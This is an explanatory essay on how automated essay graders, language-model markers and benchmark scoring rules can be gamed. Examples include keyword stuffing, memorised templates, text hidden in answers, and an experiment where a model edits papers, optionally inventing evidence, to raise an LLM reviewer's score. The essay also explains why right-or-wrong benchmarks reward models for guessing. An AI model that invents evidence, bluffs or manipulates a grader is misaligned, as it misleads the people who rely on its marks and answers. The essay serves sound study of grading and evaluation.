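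BABEL also doesn't show much about the marks of candidates who simply try to write well. Wendler and Bridgeman report that on ordinary GRE essays that argued for a position, scores from a later version of e-rater correlated at 0.79 with a human reader's marks, compared with 0.74 between two human readers. The 0.79 is much higher than the figures of about 0.4 in the 2001 study, even allowing for the change of version.

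ETS also compared GRE marks with writing the same people had done for university courses. The average mark from two readers correlated at 0.38 with the quality of the coursework, a single reader's marks at 0.31, and e-rater's at 0.24. Combining one reader's marks with e-rater's gave 0.33. For these candidates, e-rater's marks matched coursework quality less closely than one reader's did, but combining the two worked slightly better than using the reader alone.

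Coached candidates fall somewhere between these groups. Perelman quotes ETS researchers who found that e-rater gave GRE essays from mainland China over half a point more than human markers did. They suggested that coaching schools might be responsible, because students there memorise long passages that a person would recognise as slightly off topic. But other explanations are possible. Mandarin speakers often make errors with words such as "a" and "the", and in research Perelman cites, the classroom version of e-rater caught only about 40% of such errors. E-rater also gave African Americans lower marks than human markers did, which coaching wouldn't explain.

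A human marker protects better against BABEL than against coaching. According to the ETS rules that Perelman quotes, a GRE essay gets the average of one human mark and e-rater's mark if the two closely agree. If they don't, e-rater's mark is discarded and a second person marks the essay. Suppose a difference of one point counts as close agreement. A person would give a BABEL essay a 1 and e-rater would give it a 5, so e-rater's mark would be discarded and the candidate would gain nothing. If a person gives a padded essay a 3 and e-rater gives it a 4, the candidate gets 3.5, which is half a point more than the human mark.

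### Edgenuity and the list of keywords

In 2020, a 12-year-old in Los Angeles and his mother showed that it doesn't always take an expert to fool a grader, though theirs was much simpler than e-rater. Lazare Simmons got 50% on his first short-answer homework for a history class on Edgenuity, an online learning platform. Fox Business' *Students outwit remote-learning algorithm to boost grades* reports that the mark appeared less than a second after he submitted his answers. His mother, Dana Simmons, realised from the speed that no teacher had read them.

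They worked out the rest by trial and error. Lazare wrote two full sentences and then listed every keyword that might apply, which earned 100% on every assignment. The Independent quotes his mother as saying he went from an F to an A+ "without learning a thing". Another student submitted keywords when "completely clueless" and said this usually worked.

The method followed from a rule the company had published. According to Techdirt's *Students, Parents Figure Out School Is Using AI To Grade Exams*, Edgenuity stated on its website that answers to some questions got 0% if they contained no keywords and 100% if they contained at least one. On other questions, the mark depended on how many keywords the answer included. If such a question had ten keywords, a thoughtful answer that used five might get 50%, and adding the other five in any order would bring it to 100%. Wrong guesses evidently did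 not lower the score, since the long lists earned full marks.

Some students got full marks from Edgenuity's grading algorithm just by copying the question into the answer box, according to Privacy International's *Students and parents learn to game Edgenuity algorithmic grading system*, which summarises a report by Monica Chin of The Verge. More than 20,000 American schools used the platform, as did 20 of the country's 25 largest school districts, though short answers were only a small part of the work. Edgenuity did not respond to repeated requests for comment, according to the Verge passage in Slashdot's *These Students Figured Out Their Tests Were Graded by AI* (2020).

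Researchers already knew about this weakness. Cahill and colleagues describe a 2014 study in which Higgins and Heilman tested three open-source graders on real short answers to which they had added words from the question, general academic words or extra length. These simple changes had a large effect on some of the graders. Higgins and Heilman warned that nobody could tell from a grader's design alone how vulnerable it was. A school would have to test a grader with these tricks before relying on its marks.

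### Memorised templates in English tests

The stakes are higher in English-proficiency tests, which can determine whether somebody gets a job, a university place or the right to live in a country. These exams have too many possible questions for anyone to memorise an answer to each, so candidates memorise a template, a fixed essay with gaps for the topic. *A few more e-rater notes*, from the coaching website TOEFL Resources, explains how this works for TOEFL. Teachers assume that an argument about health can support almost any position, so students learn an opening sentence about improving physical condition and insert the topic.

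*Automatic Detection of Inauthentic Templated Responses in English Language Assessments* (Samant, Becker and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a full essay template from the web, with about 225 fixed words and four gaps. It begins with "a colossal upsurge in the number of people" who believe something, and ends with the claim that the benefits of something are "too great to ignore". The template contains the kind of rare words and connecting phrases that earn marks, and a candidate could use it to submit much the same essay about electric cars or school uniforms.

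Samant and colleagues developed a detector for the Pearson Test of English (PTE). It compares each answer with the exam question and with a list of known templates, allowing for small changes in wording. It treats any words that match neither as the candidate's own. If an answer has 250 words, of which 200 match a template and 20 come from the question, the candidate contributed 30 words, or 12%. A random forest flags answers based on counts and percentages like these.

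In a test on 106 answers, the detector caught 32 of the 55 that human experts had labelled as heavily templated and flagged none of the other 51. Samant and colleagues chose a cautious setting because a wrong accusation could keep a candidate from getting a visa. But the sample is small, so a detector that wrongly flagged 3% of acceptable answers would still have about a one-in-five chance of flagging none of the 51.

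The human labels were uncertain too. In a separate exercise with 4,000 answers, two readers agreed 77% of the time on whether an answer used a template, which gives an ordinary kappa of 0.45. Readers who see a template for the first time often give the candidate the benefit of the doubt, and only recognise it after seeing nearly the same words in several more essays. Perelman mentions an earlier case from Brooklyn College, where readers noticed that a whole batch of essays used "however", "accordingly" and "therefore" in the same order. Those readers had the essays together, whereas a marker who sees one such essay among many others may not notice the pattern.

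After Pearson introduced the detector, the share of answers it flagged began to fall. Recent answers and social media posts showed that candidates had switched to new templates rather than given up templates altogether. Influencers told their followers that the "algorithm had changed". When Pearson added the new templates to its list, the share rose again, then fell as candidates switched again. The published chart shows this happening after each update, although the company removed the percentages and dates.

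Pearson has since brought more people into the marking of PTE Academic. In July 2025, it announced that AI would work "alongside human experts to better detect copied or unoriginal responses" (Pearson, 2025). Pearson's *Updates to PTE Academic* confirms that for tests taken after 7 August 2025, people as well as AI mark some of the answers, though people never judge pronunciation or fluency. Pearson also added two speaking tasks. In one, candidates listen to a three-person discussion of up to three minutes and then summarise it, which should be harder to do from a memorised text because the content is new.

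The announcements include no figures on how many templates the human markers catch. Markers often miss a template the first time they see it, so they will probably catch more if the software shows them earlier essays with the same wording.

### Candidates who learn while chasing marks

A candidate who aims at the score may still learn something. Students can raise their e-rater mark by practising until their spelling errors disappear, which also improves their writing, or by repeating a paragraph six times, which makes it worse. Many cases are less clear. According to the passage on Slashdot, Lazare usually found his keywords in the article or video that the question was about, so he went back to the material, even if his mother thought he had learned nothing from it. Someone who memorises a list of rare words has a larger vocabulary but may not know when to use it.

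The exam mark can't separate students who learned to write better from those who just learned the exam, because it rises for both. A school could tell them apart by setting a different piece of writing, such as a letter of complaint, and having people mark it without knowing how the students had prepared. If two students had both raised their machine mark from 3 to 4, but only one now wrote a better letter, the other had probably just learned the exam.

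Pearson's detector seems to have changed what coaches teach. Samant and colleagues report that online videos increasingly warn that a template alone won't earn a high score. The videos tell candidates to write about the actual question, fill the gaps with more than single words, and check their grammar and spelling. A candidate who follows that advice has to write some correct English, which is closer to what the test should measure. But the advice still starts from a template, and Samant and colleagues don't show that anyone's English has improved. Coaches also have little reason to post a template in a public video if it isn't yet on Pearson's list.

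## Language models that mark student writing

A grader that adds up measured features can give top marks to BABEL's nonsense essays. A language model, a program trained on a vast amount of text to predict the next word, can process more of an essay's meaning. It can summarise an argument, point out that one paragraph contradicts another, and explain a mark in words. Researchers have begun to test how closely these models' marks match those of human markers, and whether students can still raise their marks without writing better.

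### From a rubric to a mark

The simplest method needs no marked essays. An examiner gives the model a text, called a prompt, that contains the question, the student's answer and usually a rubric that describes what earns each mark. The model replies with a mark and often a short explanation.

Examiners can also give the model sample answers that people have already marked, to show it how strict to be. *Evaluating Austrian A-Level German Essays with Large Language Models* (Kubesch, Huber and Havas, 2026) tested several ways of doing this with essays from Austria's school-leaving exam. One prompt contained the best essay, the worst and an average one. Another contained the essays most similar to the one the model had to mark. In a third version, the model graded sample essays one at a time and received the correct grade after each guess. The model graded too harshly when the samples ran from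 best to worst, and too generously when they ran from worst to best.

A developer with a few hundred marked essays can instead fine-tune the model, which means training it further on those essays. In *Investigating first-language bias in LLM-based automated essay scoring*, Gayed (2026) used a version of Google's Gemma 3 that he had fine-tuned on 480 essays and their human scores. As with regression, training moves the model's scores closer to the human ones. But a fine-tuned language model doesn't have a short list of weights that its owner can read and change, as e-rater does.

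Language models usually generate text partly at random, so the same answer can get different marks on different runs. Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, used this variation to decide which answers a person should mark. They ran the model Qwen 2.5 72B ten times on each short answer to a science question. If enough runs gave the same mark, that mark stood. Otherwise, the answer went to a person. With a threshold of 80%, for example, a mark given by nine of the ten runs would stand, but an answer on which the runs split six to four would go to a person.

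The table shows what happened when they raised the threshold from 55% to 95%, which in effect required all ten runs to agree.

| Labels | Share the model marked itself | Accuracy on that share |
|---|---|---|
| Correct or incorrect | 98.2%, falling to 85.6% | 77.4%, rising to 81.1% |
| Five labels, such as "partially correct" | 92.8%, falling to 54% | 59.3%, rising to 64.1% |

We can work out from these figures that the model had been right on only about 52% of the extra answers that the stricter rule sent to people in the two-label task. That is little better than chance, so the rule picked out answers that needed a person to mark them. The five-label result is less encouraging, because people would have to mark nearly half the answers and more than a third of the model's remaining marks would still be wrong, even though all ten runs had agreed on them. Repeated runs can expose random errors,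 but not a mistake that the model makes every time.

### How closely the marks agree

The Austrian study covered 101 exams, each with two pieces of writing and a final grade from 1 (the best) to 5. Kubesch and colleagues began with four open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Mixtral gave almost everything a 3, DeepSeek-R1 never gave anything better than a 3, and Qwen3 was very strict. The researchers ran most of their tests on the fourth model, Llama 3.3 70B.

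With only the rubric, Llama matched the human final grade 20.8% of the time, about as often as a random choice among five grades would. Its best result was 32.8%, from a prompt that included three sample essays and told it to reason step by step. But weighted kappa fell from 0.29 to 0.23, so the step-by-step version was right more often but its errors tended to be larger. That run apparently left out many of the 101 exams, because no whole number of exams out of 101 gives 32.8%, while 19 out of 58 does. On individual criteria, the highest agreement was 40.6%, for the structure of the longer text.

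Kubesch and colleagues conclude that these models are not accurate enough for real grading. The study may understate what the models can do, because the exam authority supplied scans of printed pages, and the models treated some text-recognition errors as the students' mistakes. Only one person had graded each exam, so we don't know how often a second teacher would have agreed.

Kucia, Chakraborty and Wróblewska (2026), in *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics*, tested five open-weight models without fine-tuning on nearly 40,000 essays. Llama 3.1 70B came closest to the human marks, ahead of a version almost six times its size. The table compares some of its results with those from Austria and from Gayed's fine-tuned model.

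| Writing | Essays | Model | Exact agreement | Weighted kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austrian exams, rubric only | 101 | Llama 3.3 70B | 21% | 0.29 |
| Austrian exams, rubric and sample essays | 101 | Llama 3.3 70B | 25% | 0.43 |
| American school essays, one overall mark out of 6 | 24,728 | Llama 3.1 70B | 47% | 0.60 |
| English learners' essays, mark for grammar | 6,482 | Llama 3.1 70B | 7% | 0.20 |
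| TOEFL essays, three broad bands | 12,100 | Gemma 3 27B, fine-tuned | 78% | 0.70 |

The model's 78% accuracy is less impressive than it looks, because a program that put every TOEFL essay in the middle band would have been right 54% of the time. But the essays answered eight questions that were not in the fine-tuning data, and the model was about equally accurate on each question.

In the 2012 contest, the median engine had a weighted kappa of at least 0.66 on every set of essays. Llama's 0.60 is lower, but it marked different essays, and the 2012 engines had trained on marked answers to the questions they were tested on. Processing meaning evidently doesn't guarantee closer agreement with people. But Kucia and colleagues left out the stronger commercial models, so we can't tell from their figures how well the best current systems would do.

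The models also tended to be too harsh. On the English learners' essays, Llama marked grammar about one point lower than people did on a five-point scale. Kucia and colleagues recommend having people mark a small set of essays, measuring the average difference from the model's marks, and correcting for it. Five essays were usually enough to detect the harshness on grammar. But adding a point to every mark wouldn't change the order of the students, so it wouldn't fix any errors in the model's ranking. Llama's marks were also closer together than the human marks, which makes strong and weak essays harder to tell apart.

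A detailed rubric helped when Llama gave one overall mark, raising agreement (weighted kappa) from 0.53 to 0.60. When Llama had to give six separate marks, agreement was usually better if the prompt only named the qualities, perhaps because the long descriptions interfered with each other.

### Padding no longer works so well

Kucia and colleagues checked whether the model favoured long essays. On the American school essays, length correlated at 0.71 with the human marks but only 0.47 with Llama's. On the English learners' essays, it correlated at 0.18 with the human marks and 0.33 with Llama's. A model that hasn't been trained on marked essays doesn't copy a particular group of markers' preference for length, as a regression formula does, but it can still have its own.

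These correlations come from students who weren't trying to fool a language model. In *Measuring What Matters—or What's Convenient?*, Walsh and Ivan (2026) deliberately padded 545 answers from a test of personal and professional skills, which asks students how they would handle situations such as a quarrel over a group project. A model from the GPT-5 series judges whether an answer shows the relevant behaviour, and a regression formula turns those judgements into a score from 1 to 5.

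| Change to the answer | Average words | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.11 |
| Whole answer repeated | 107 | 2.82 |
| Sentence naming the skill in question | 62 | 3.09 |
| Summary of the situation added | 96 | 3.12 |
| Stock sentence promising a respectful, non-judgemental approach | 66 | 3.28 |

Walsh and Ivan's grader gave lower scores for repetition, the crudest trick used against e-rater in 2001. It also penalised off-topic answers heavily, and random changes to as many as 30% of the characters made almost no difference to the score. Not every modern grader penalises repetition. Walsh and Ivan cite an earlier neural-network grader whose scores rose by an average of 0.93 points on a six-point scale when researchers duplicated the answers.

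The stock sentence raised the score by only 0.17 points, but candidates who memorise templates rely on the same weakness. Walsh and Ivan tested just one sentence, so we don't know how much a paragraph of such promises would raise the score. They also work for Acuity Insights, which built the grader, and the company's test isn't meant to measure writing ability. The result is evidence that a developer can make a grader resist padding, but it doesn't show that most graders do.

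Deng and colleagues had more mixed results with science answers. Paraphrasing hardly affected their grader's accuracy, but typing errors and filler words reduced it, and replacing words with synonyms reduced it most. Some of the synonyms changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so some of the lower marks were justified. In a few cases an empty answer got credit because the model filled in the missing reasoning from the reference answer. Text hidden in an answer can also sway a model's mark, although this grader rejected more than 90% of the adversarial answers in the tests.

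### Marks for sounding right

A student may gain more by changing the style of an essay than by making it longer. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav, Danve and Shaw (2026) wrote 20 short essays in standard academic English and rewrote each in three ways without changing the content. They told two models to mark only the content and not to penalise grammar, informal language or non-standard English. The table shows how many points out of 10 the rewritten essays lost on average.

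| Rewritten with | Llama 3.3 70B | Qwen 2.5 72B |
|---|---|---|
| Informal language | 1.90 | 1.20 |
| Non-native phrasing | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| Grammar errors | 0.60 | 0.30 |

The same changes lowered scores little or not at all for answers to maths and programming questions, where the model could compare the answer with a definite solution. An essay has no such solution, and a casual version of an argument may be less precise, even if its writer meant to keep the content the same. Jadhav and colleagues didn't have people mark the rewritten essays separately, so we can't tell whether human markers would have ignored the style. Even so, a drop of nearly two points is large for style, which the model was instructed to disregard.

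Walsh and Ivan's grader may have handled bad spelling better because it checked for particular behaviour, such as suggesting a way to resolve a conflict. Jadhav and colleagues asked for a general judgement of quality, which leaves more room for style to affect the mark. Nobody has compared the two approaches on the same essays, but it would be useful to do so before a school writes its rubric.

Some models also favour prose that resembles their own. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which language-model graders rated essays by a GPT model higher than essays by people. It also cites evidence that GPT-4 gives higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text whose words are easy for a language model to predict. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), language-model reviewers preferred research papers written by language models. Those papers were shorter than the human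 ones but had longer words and a more varied vocabulary. When a model polished the human papers, they became more like the machine-written ones on most of these measures, and their scores rose.

A model that prefers machine-written work may be biased, or the work may be better. *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026) partly tests this, though with feedback on students' work rather than essays. The models scored their own feedback higher than human experts did, and scored teaching assistants' feedback lower. If experts are the standard, the models overrated their own writing. If a student had a chatbot polish an essay, a similar model might therefore give it a higher mark than a teacher would.

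### Students with different first languages

A grader that responds to style may treat groups of students differently. Gayed used 12,100 TOEFL essays by speakers of 11 languages, and ETS had published only whether each essay's human score was low, medium or high. Within the same band, the model scored essays by speakers of German, French, Italian and Spanish 0.21 to 0.33 points higher, on a five-point scale, than essays by speakers of Japanese, Korean and Chinese.

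Gaps of that size can change the band an essay receives. Among essays that ETS had rated low, the model moved 52% of the European group's into a higher band, compared with 34% of the East Asian group's. It agreed with ETS on 86% of the high-rated essays by German speakers but only 52% of those by Japanese speakers. The fine-tuning data doesn't seem to be the cause, because it contained about as many essays by Korean speakers as by Spanish speakers, yet the model scored the Korean speakers lower than average for their band and the Spanish speakers higher.

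Gayed leaves two explanations open. The model may be reacting to features of a first language that shouldn't affect the mark, or the European group's essays may be better than others in the same band, since the high band, for example, covers every score from 4 to 5. The published figures give some support to the second explanation. The languages whose speakers got the largest share of high ratings from ETS are almost exactly the ones the model favoured within each band, and we would expect stronger groups to be nearer the top of a band too. But the same pattern would appear if the model used signs of a writer's first language as a clue to the essay's quality, which would be unfair to a Japanese speaker who wrote unusually well. The exact human scores would help settle the question, but the public data doesn't include them.

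Other studies of group differences are similarly hard to interpret. *Does the Prompt-based Large Language Model Recognize Students' Demographics and Introduce Bias* (2025) found that the model made larger scoring errors for non-native writers than for native writers when it correctly identified their language background, but not when it misidentified it. The model may have used the background to set the mark, or the essays with the clearest signs of another language may have been harder to mark. The study found minimal differences between male and female students. *Bridging the LLM Accessibility Divide?* (2025) found little bias by race or age in most of the models it compared, with gaps of up to 5% on two types of writing.

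### Ten rounds with a machine reviewer

Most of these studies tested a grader on writing that nobody had revised to get a higher score from it. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) tested the effect of such revision, using research papers instead of student essays. The study used 984 papers submitted to ACL Rolling Review, which handles peer review for the main conferences on language technology. One copy of the model Qwen3.6-35B reviewed each paper and gave it an overall score from 1 to 5. Another copy used the review to edit the paper, and the process ran for ten rounds.

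They gave the editing model three different instructions and had the reviewer score the unedited papers repeatedly. The effect size in the table is the average change in score, in standard deviations.

| Edits | Score rose | Stayed the same | Fell | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 45% | 28% | −0.03 |
| Cosmetic changes only | 36% | 42% | 22% | 0.20 |
| General improvements | 31% | 44% | 25% | 0.07 |
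| Anything, including invented evidence | 36% | 36% | 28% | 0.10 |

Scores rose for 36% of papers after cosmetic changes, but this overstates the gain, because the score of an unedited paper also rose 27% of the time. When the reviewer scored the same paper three times with the same prompt, its scores differed for 79% of papers. For every hundred papers, the edits led to about nine more scores rising and six fewer falling, a small effect but too large to be chance. The effect was larger for papers that the conferences had rejected, where 42% of scores rose and 19% fell.

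Allowing the editing model to invent evidence didn't help more than cosmetic editing. The model mostly added descriptions of experiments that nobody had carried out, and rarely used the options to change results or make up evidence. Hatzel and colleagues suggest that its safety training held it back, or that the reviewer marked down the additions because they contradicted the rest of the paper.

Hatzel and colleagues are unsure whether the higher scores reflect better papers or gaming. Clearer wording and corrected grammar may do little to improve the research itself, which suggests gaming. But the model that made cosmetic changes also often rearranged the text, and a better-organised paper is easier to follow. No human reviewers read the edited versions, so the experiment can't show which explanation is right.

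The conditions also favoured the author, because the editor had reviews from the same model and prompt that produced the final score. A real author would have to guess which model the reviewer used, and the researchers didn't test whether the gain carried over to another model. But their process went on to the next round even if the score hadn't improved. An author could instead keep all the drafts and submit the one with the highest score, although part of that score would be luck because the reviewer is so inconsistent.

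### Human checks in national exams

Estonia is considering using language models to mark its national essay exams, which people currently mark. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT and Gemini models the official rubric and 1,545 essays from a trial of the country's computer-based exams. They report that automated scoring can perform about as well as human markers, and that its marks tend to fall within the range of human marks. The government agency that runs the exams supplied the essays, and its exam software already marks some reading and listening tasks. The country plans to introduce the computer-based exam for 15- and 16-year-olds in 2027.

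The current system for the upper secondary exam shows how much checking human marks need. Two people mark each essay independently, and the student gets the average. If the marks differ by more than 30%, a third person reads the essay. According to figures the agency gave the researchers, this happened to 5.5% of 7,220 essays in 2023 and 8.5% of 7,672 in 2024. Few students appealed, but 51% of the 69 appeals in 2023 and 60% of the 96 in 2024 led to a higher mark.

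Karjus and colleagues propose that the model's marks should support the human markers, who would remain responsible for the final score. The European Union's AI Act classes systems that evaluate learning outcomes as high-risk and requires human oversight of them. Karjus and colleagues take this to mean that an EU country can't leave the marking of an important exam entirely to a machine. Pearson already has people mark some PTE Academic answers alongside its software.

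How well human review guards against a model's marking errors depends on which essays people read and whether they mark them before seeing the model's marks. If people read only the essays on which repeated runs disagree, they may never see an essay that loses two points for informal language on every run. Marking a random sample as well would reveal this pattern. People would also need to mark each essay before seeing the model's mark, which could otherwise influence theirs. Estonia's two markers likewise give their marks before seeing each other's.

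## Right-or-wrong marking and the incentive to guess

People disagree about essay marks partly because an essay has no single right answer. A quiz question usually has one, so it can be marked with a simpler rule that gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or a blank. A program can apply this rule to thousands of answers without judging style. But a student who has no idea of the answer loses nothing by making one up.

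### Why a guess beats a blank

If a guess has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is:

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × 0 = *p*

Under right-or-wrong marking, a blank and a wrong answer both score 0, so a guess with any chance of being right scores better on average than a blank. Suppose a quiz has 100 questions with four options each. A student who knows 60 answers and leaves the rest blank scores 60. Another student who knows the same 60 and guesses at random on the other 40 will score 70 on average.

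In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that leaving a blank is never the best response under this rule, whatever the test-taker believes. The proof requires only a finite list of possible responses, at least one of which is right. The test-taker's estimates of each response's chance of being right must then add up to at least 1, so at least one estimate must be above zero.

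They use this result to help explain why language models hallucinate (confidently state plausible falsehoods). When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

### The case against the benchmarks

Developers compare language models on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Kalai and colleagues imagine two models with the same knowledge. One says "I don't know" when unsure, and the other always guesses. The model that guesses scores higher on any benchmark with right-or-wrong marking, even though most users would be better off with the other one.

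To see how common such marking is, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from four well-known leaderboards. Nine mark each answer, or each part of it, as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". They include multiple-choice science questions, competition mathematics and SWE-bench, which runs software tests on a model's code. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to mark replies from 1 to 10. Under its rubric, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with problems such as hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so an honest "I don't know" could still score lower than a bluff.

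The survey is small and dates from mid-2025. Kalai and colleagues chose famous benchmarks rather than a random sample, which suits their argument because it is about the scores developers care about most. One of the leaderboards is part of a much larger collection that does include tests where "I don't know" is often the right answer.

The argument is weaker on how benchmarks affect models. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a post about the paper, says evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". The claim is that developers keep the data, methods and models that score well, and so favour guessing without meaning to. This is plausible, but the survey covers only marking rules, not developers' decisions.

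### Two models, one set of questions

The post compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| No answer | 52% | 1% |

The older o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy. But when gpt-5-thinking-mini gave an answer, it was right about 46% of the time, compared with 24% for o4-mini. Even a penalty of 0.05 points per wrong answer would reverse the ranking, with gpt-5-thinking-mini scoring 20.7 points per hundred questions and o4-mini 20.25.

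SimpleQA records everything needed for this comparison. According to OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA*, a model should ideally get as many answers right as possible while minimising wrong ones, and the benchmark counts "not attempted" separately. Reporting only accuracy leaves out how many of the other questions the model answered wrongly and how many it did not attempt.

OpenAI had an interest in this argument because its newer model looked worse by the usual measure. A later test supports the argument better. In the peer-reviewed version of the paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5-mini and o4-mini on SimpleQA with and without an instruction to make their best guess.

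| | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, no instruction | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, no instruction | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

With the instruction, GPT-5-mini overtook o4-mini in accuracy, so it had scored lower without the instruction because it declined to answer more often, not because it knew less. The instruction raised its share of right answers by 5.8 percentage points and its share of wrong answers by 55.9. Only about one in eleven of the extra answers was right, but they still raised its accuracy score.

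### Errors that begin in pretraining

Kalai and colleagues also show that false statements can originate in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next word, even if everything in the training text is true.

The proof compares writing a valid statement with the easier task of judging whether a given statement is valid. Apart from two correction terms, a model's error rate at writing is at least twice its error rate at judging. The corrections are small if each question has far more wrong answers than valid ones and the model is well calibrated, which roughly means that statements it assigns a 70% probability are true about 70% of the time.

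A model can learn to judge spelling because spelling follows patterns, but a stranger's birthday doesn't, so a model that has never seen the date can't tell it from the other 364. Kalai and colleagues estimate that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the pretrained model should hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays. Models rarely get capital cities wrong, because they appear many times in the training text. But models have often invented references, even though publications also tend to appear in many places. Kalai and colleagues suggest this may be due to the way models represent publications.

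This part of the argument doesn't depend on benchmarks, since pretraining would still produce false birthdays if every benchmark changed its rules. Later training is supposed to remove the errors, and the claim about marking is meant to explain why some of them survive. Changing the rules would give developers more reason to teach their models to say "I don't know".

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) discusses this account alongside two others, including a 2024 proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can avoid hallucination on every input. Kalai and colleagues reply that a program could answer a fixed list of questions from a database, do sums with a calculator, and say "I don't know" to everything else. But Xu and colleagues define hallucination more broadly, as any mismatch between the model's output and the true answer, so they would presumably count "I don't know"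 as a failure too.

The other account concerns human feedback. Developers often train models on people's ratings, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) notes that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. This is a more serious difficulty for Kalai and colleagues' proposal, because training on such ratings would still reward bluffing after the benchmarks changed. Kalai and colleagues don't estimate how much each cause contributes.

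### What a wrong answer should cost

Their repair is to charge for errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a blank 0 and a wrong answer costs *L* points, the expected score of a guess is:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above zero only if *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the examiner sets:

*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75 / 0.25, or 3 points. (The 2025 version of the paper prints 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the 2026 version.) The table shows the expected score of answers at three levels of confidence.

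| Threshold | Cost of a wrong answer | 0.2 chance of being right | 0.75 chance | 0.95 chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 1 | −0.6 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −2.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −7 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The penalty for a wrong answer works like the delivery robot's penalty for a broken parcel. If a wrong answer loses 3 points, three right answers make up for it, so a model that is right 75% of the time gains as many points as it loses.

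An examiner can get the same effect by giving *t* points for a blank and none for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.75, the scores for right, blank and wrong are then 1, 0.75 and 0 instead of 1, 0 and −3. Subtracting 0.75 from each score and multiplying by 4 turns the first set into the second, so the best decision on every question stays the same.

Several exams for humans deduct points for wrong answers, or used to, including India's JEE and older versions of the American SAT. On a question with five options, a deduction of a quarter of a point gives a blind guess an expected score of zero. A student who can rule out one option should still guess, because the expected score rises to 1/4 − 3/4 × 1/4, or about 0.06.

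The right threshold for answering depends on how much harm an error would do. Kalai and colleagues point out that an invented acronym does less harm than a wrong capacity limit for a lift. They therefore propose open rubrics, which state the penalty for a wrong answer in the question itself. Models are then told how cautious to be, and developers don't have to agree on one threshold for every purpose. Kalai and colleagues also want existing benchmarks to use open rubrics, because specialized hallucination tests rarely appear on the main leaderboards.

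### Models that know the penalty

Kalai and colleagues tested this on SimpleQA with four models and a simple method for reducing errors. Each model answered every question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, it gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. Each cell in the table gives the average score without this check, then with it.

| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Errors cost 1 point, rule not stated | Errors cost 1 point, rule stated |
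|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When wrong answers lost a point, it raised every model's score, whether or not the question stated the scoring rule. Stating the rule also helped without the check, raising Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22.

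Kalai and colleagues also report that the check helped when the question said there was no penalty, but the gains were only 0.01 or 0.02. This result is less relevant because in this condition the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

When the penalty for a wrong answer was 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the check, which is worse than leaving the whole test blank. The question stated the penalty, and the models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not enough to avoid a negative score.

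Some published results now penalize errors. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, includes a "net score" that adds 1 point for a right answer and subtracts 1 for a wrong one. This sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50% on every question. Kalai and colleagues consider that arguably better than a threshold of zero, but not right for every use. They also concede that tests that don't state their rule have an advantage, since real users rarely mention a confidence threshold either.

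### Penalties during training

A benchmark can influence which model a developer chooses, but a penalty in the reward function changes the model directly. According to *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026), TruthRL takes away as much for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one, which fixes the confidence threshold for answering at 50%, while Reinforced Hesitation trains a separate model for each penalty. The paper's own method trains one model to follow whatever confidence target the user states, and the paper reports that this largely preserved the model's other abilities.

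*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) gives 1 point both for a right answer and for admitting uncertainty, and 0 for a wrong answer. After training, the model Qwen3-8B abstained on 55.2% of the questions in a factual set and 27.5% in a hard science set. When it did answer, its accuracy rose from 22.3% to 40.2% on the factual questions and from 49.4% to 60.9% on the science ones. Under this rule, a model could get a perfect score by abstaining on every question. Qwen3-8B didn't go that far, so either training stopped before it reached that point or something else in the training kept it answering.

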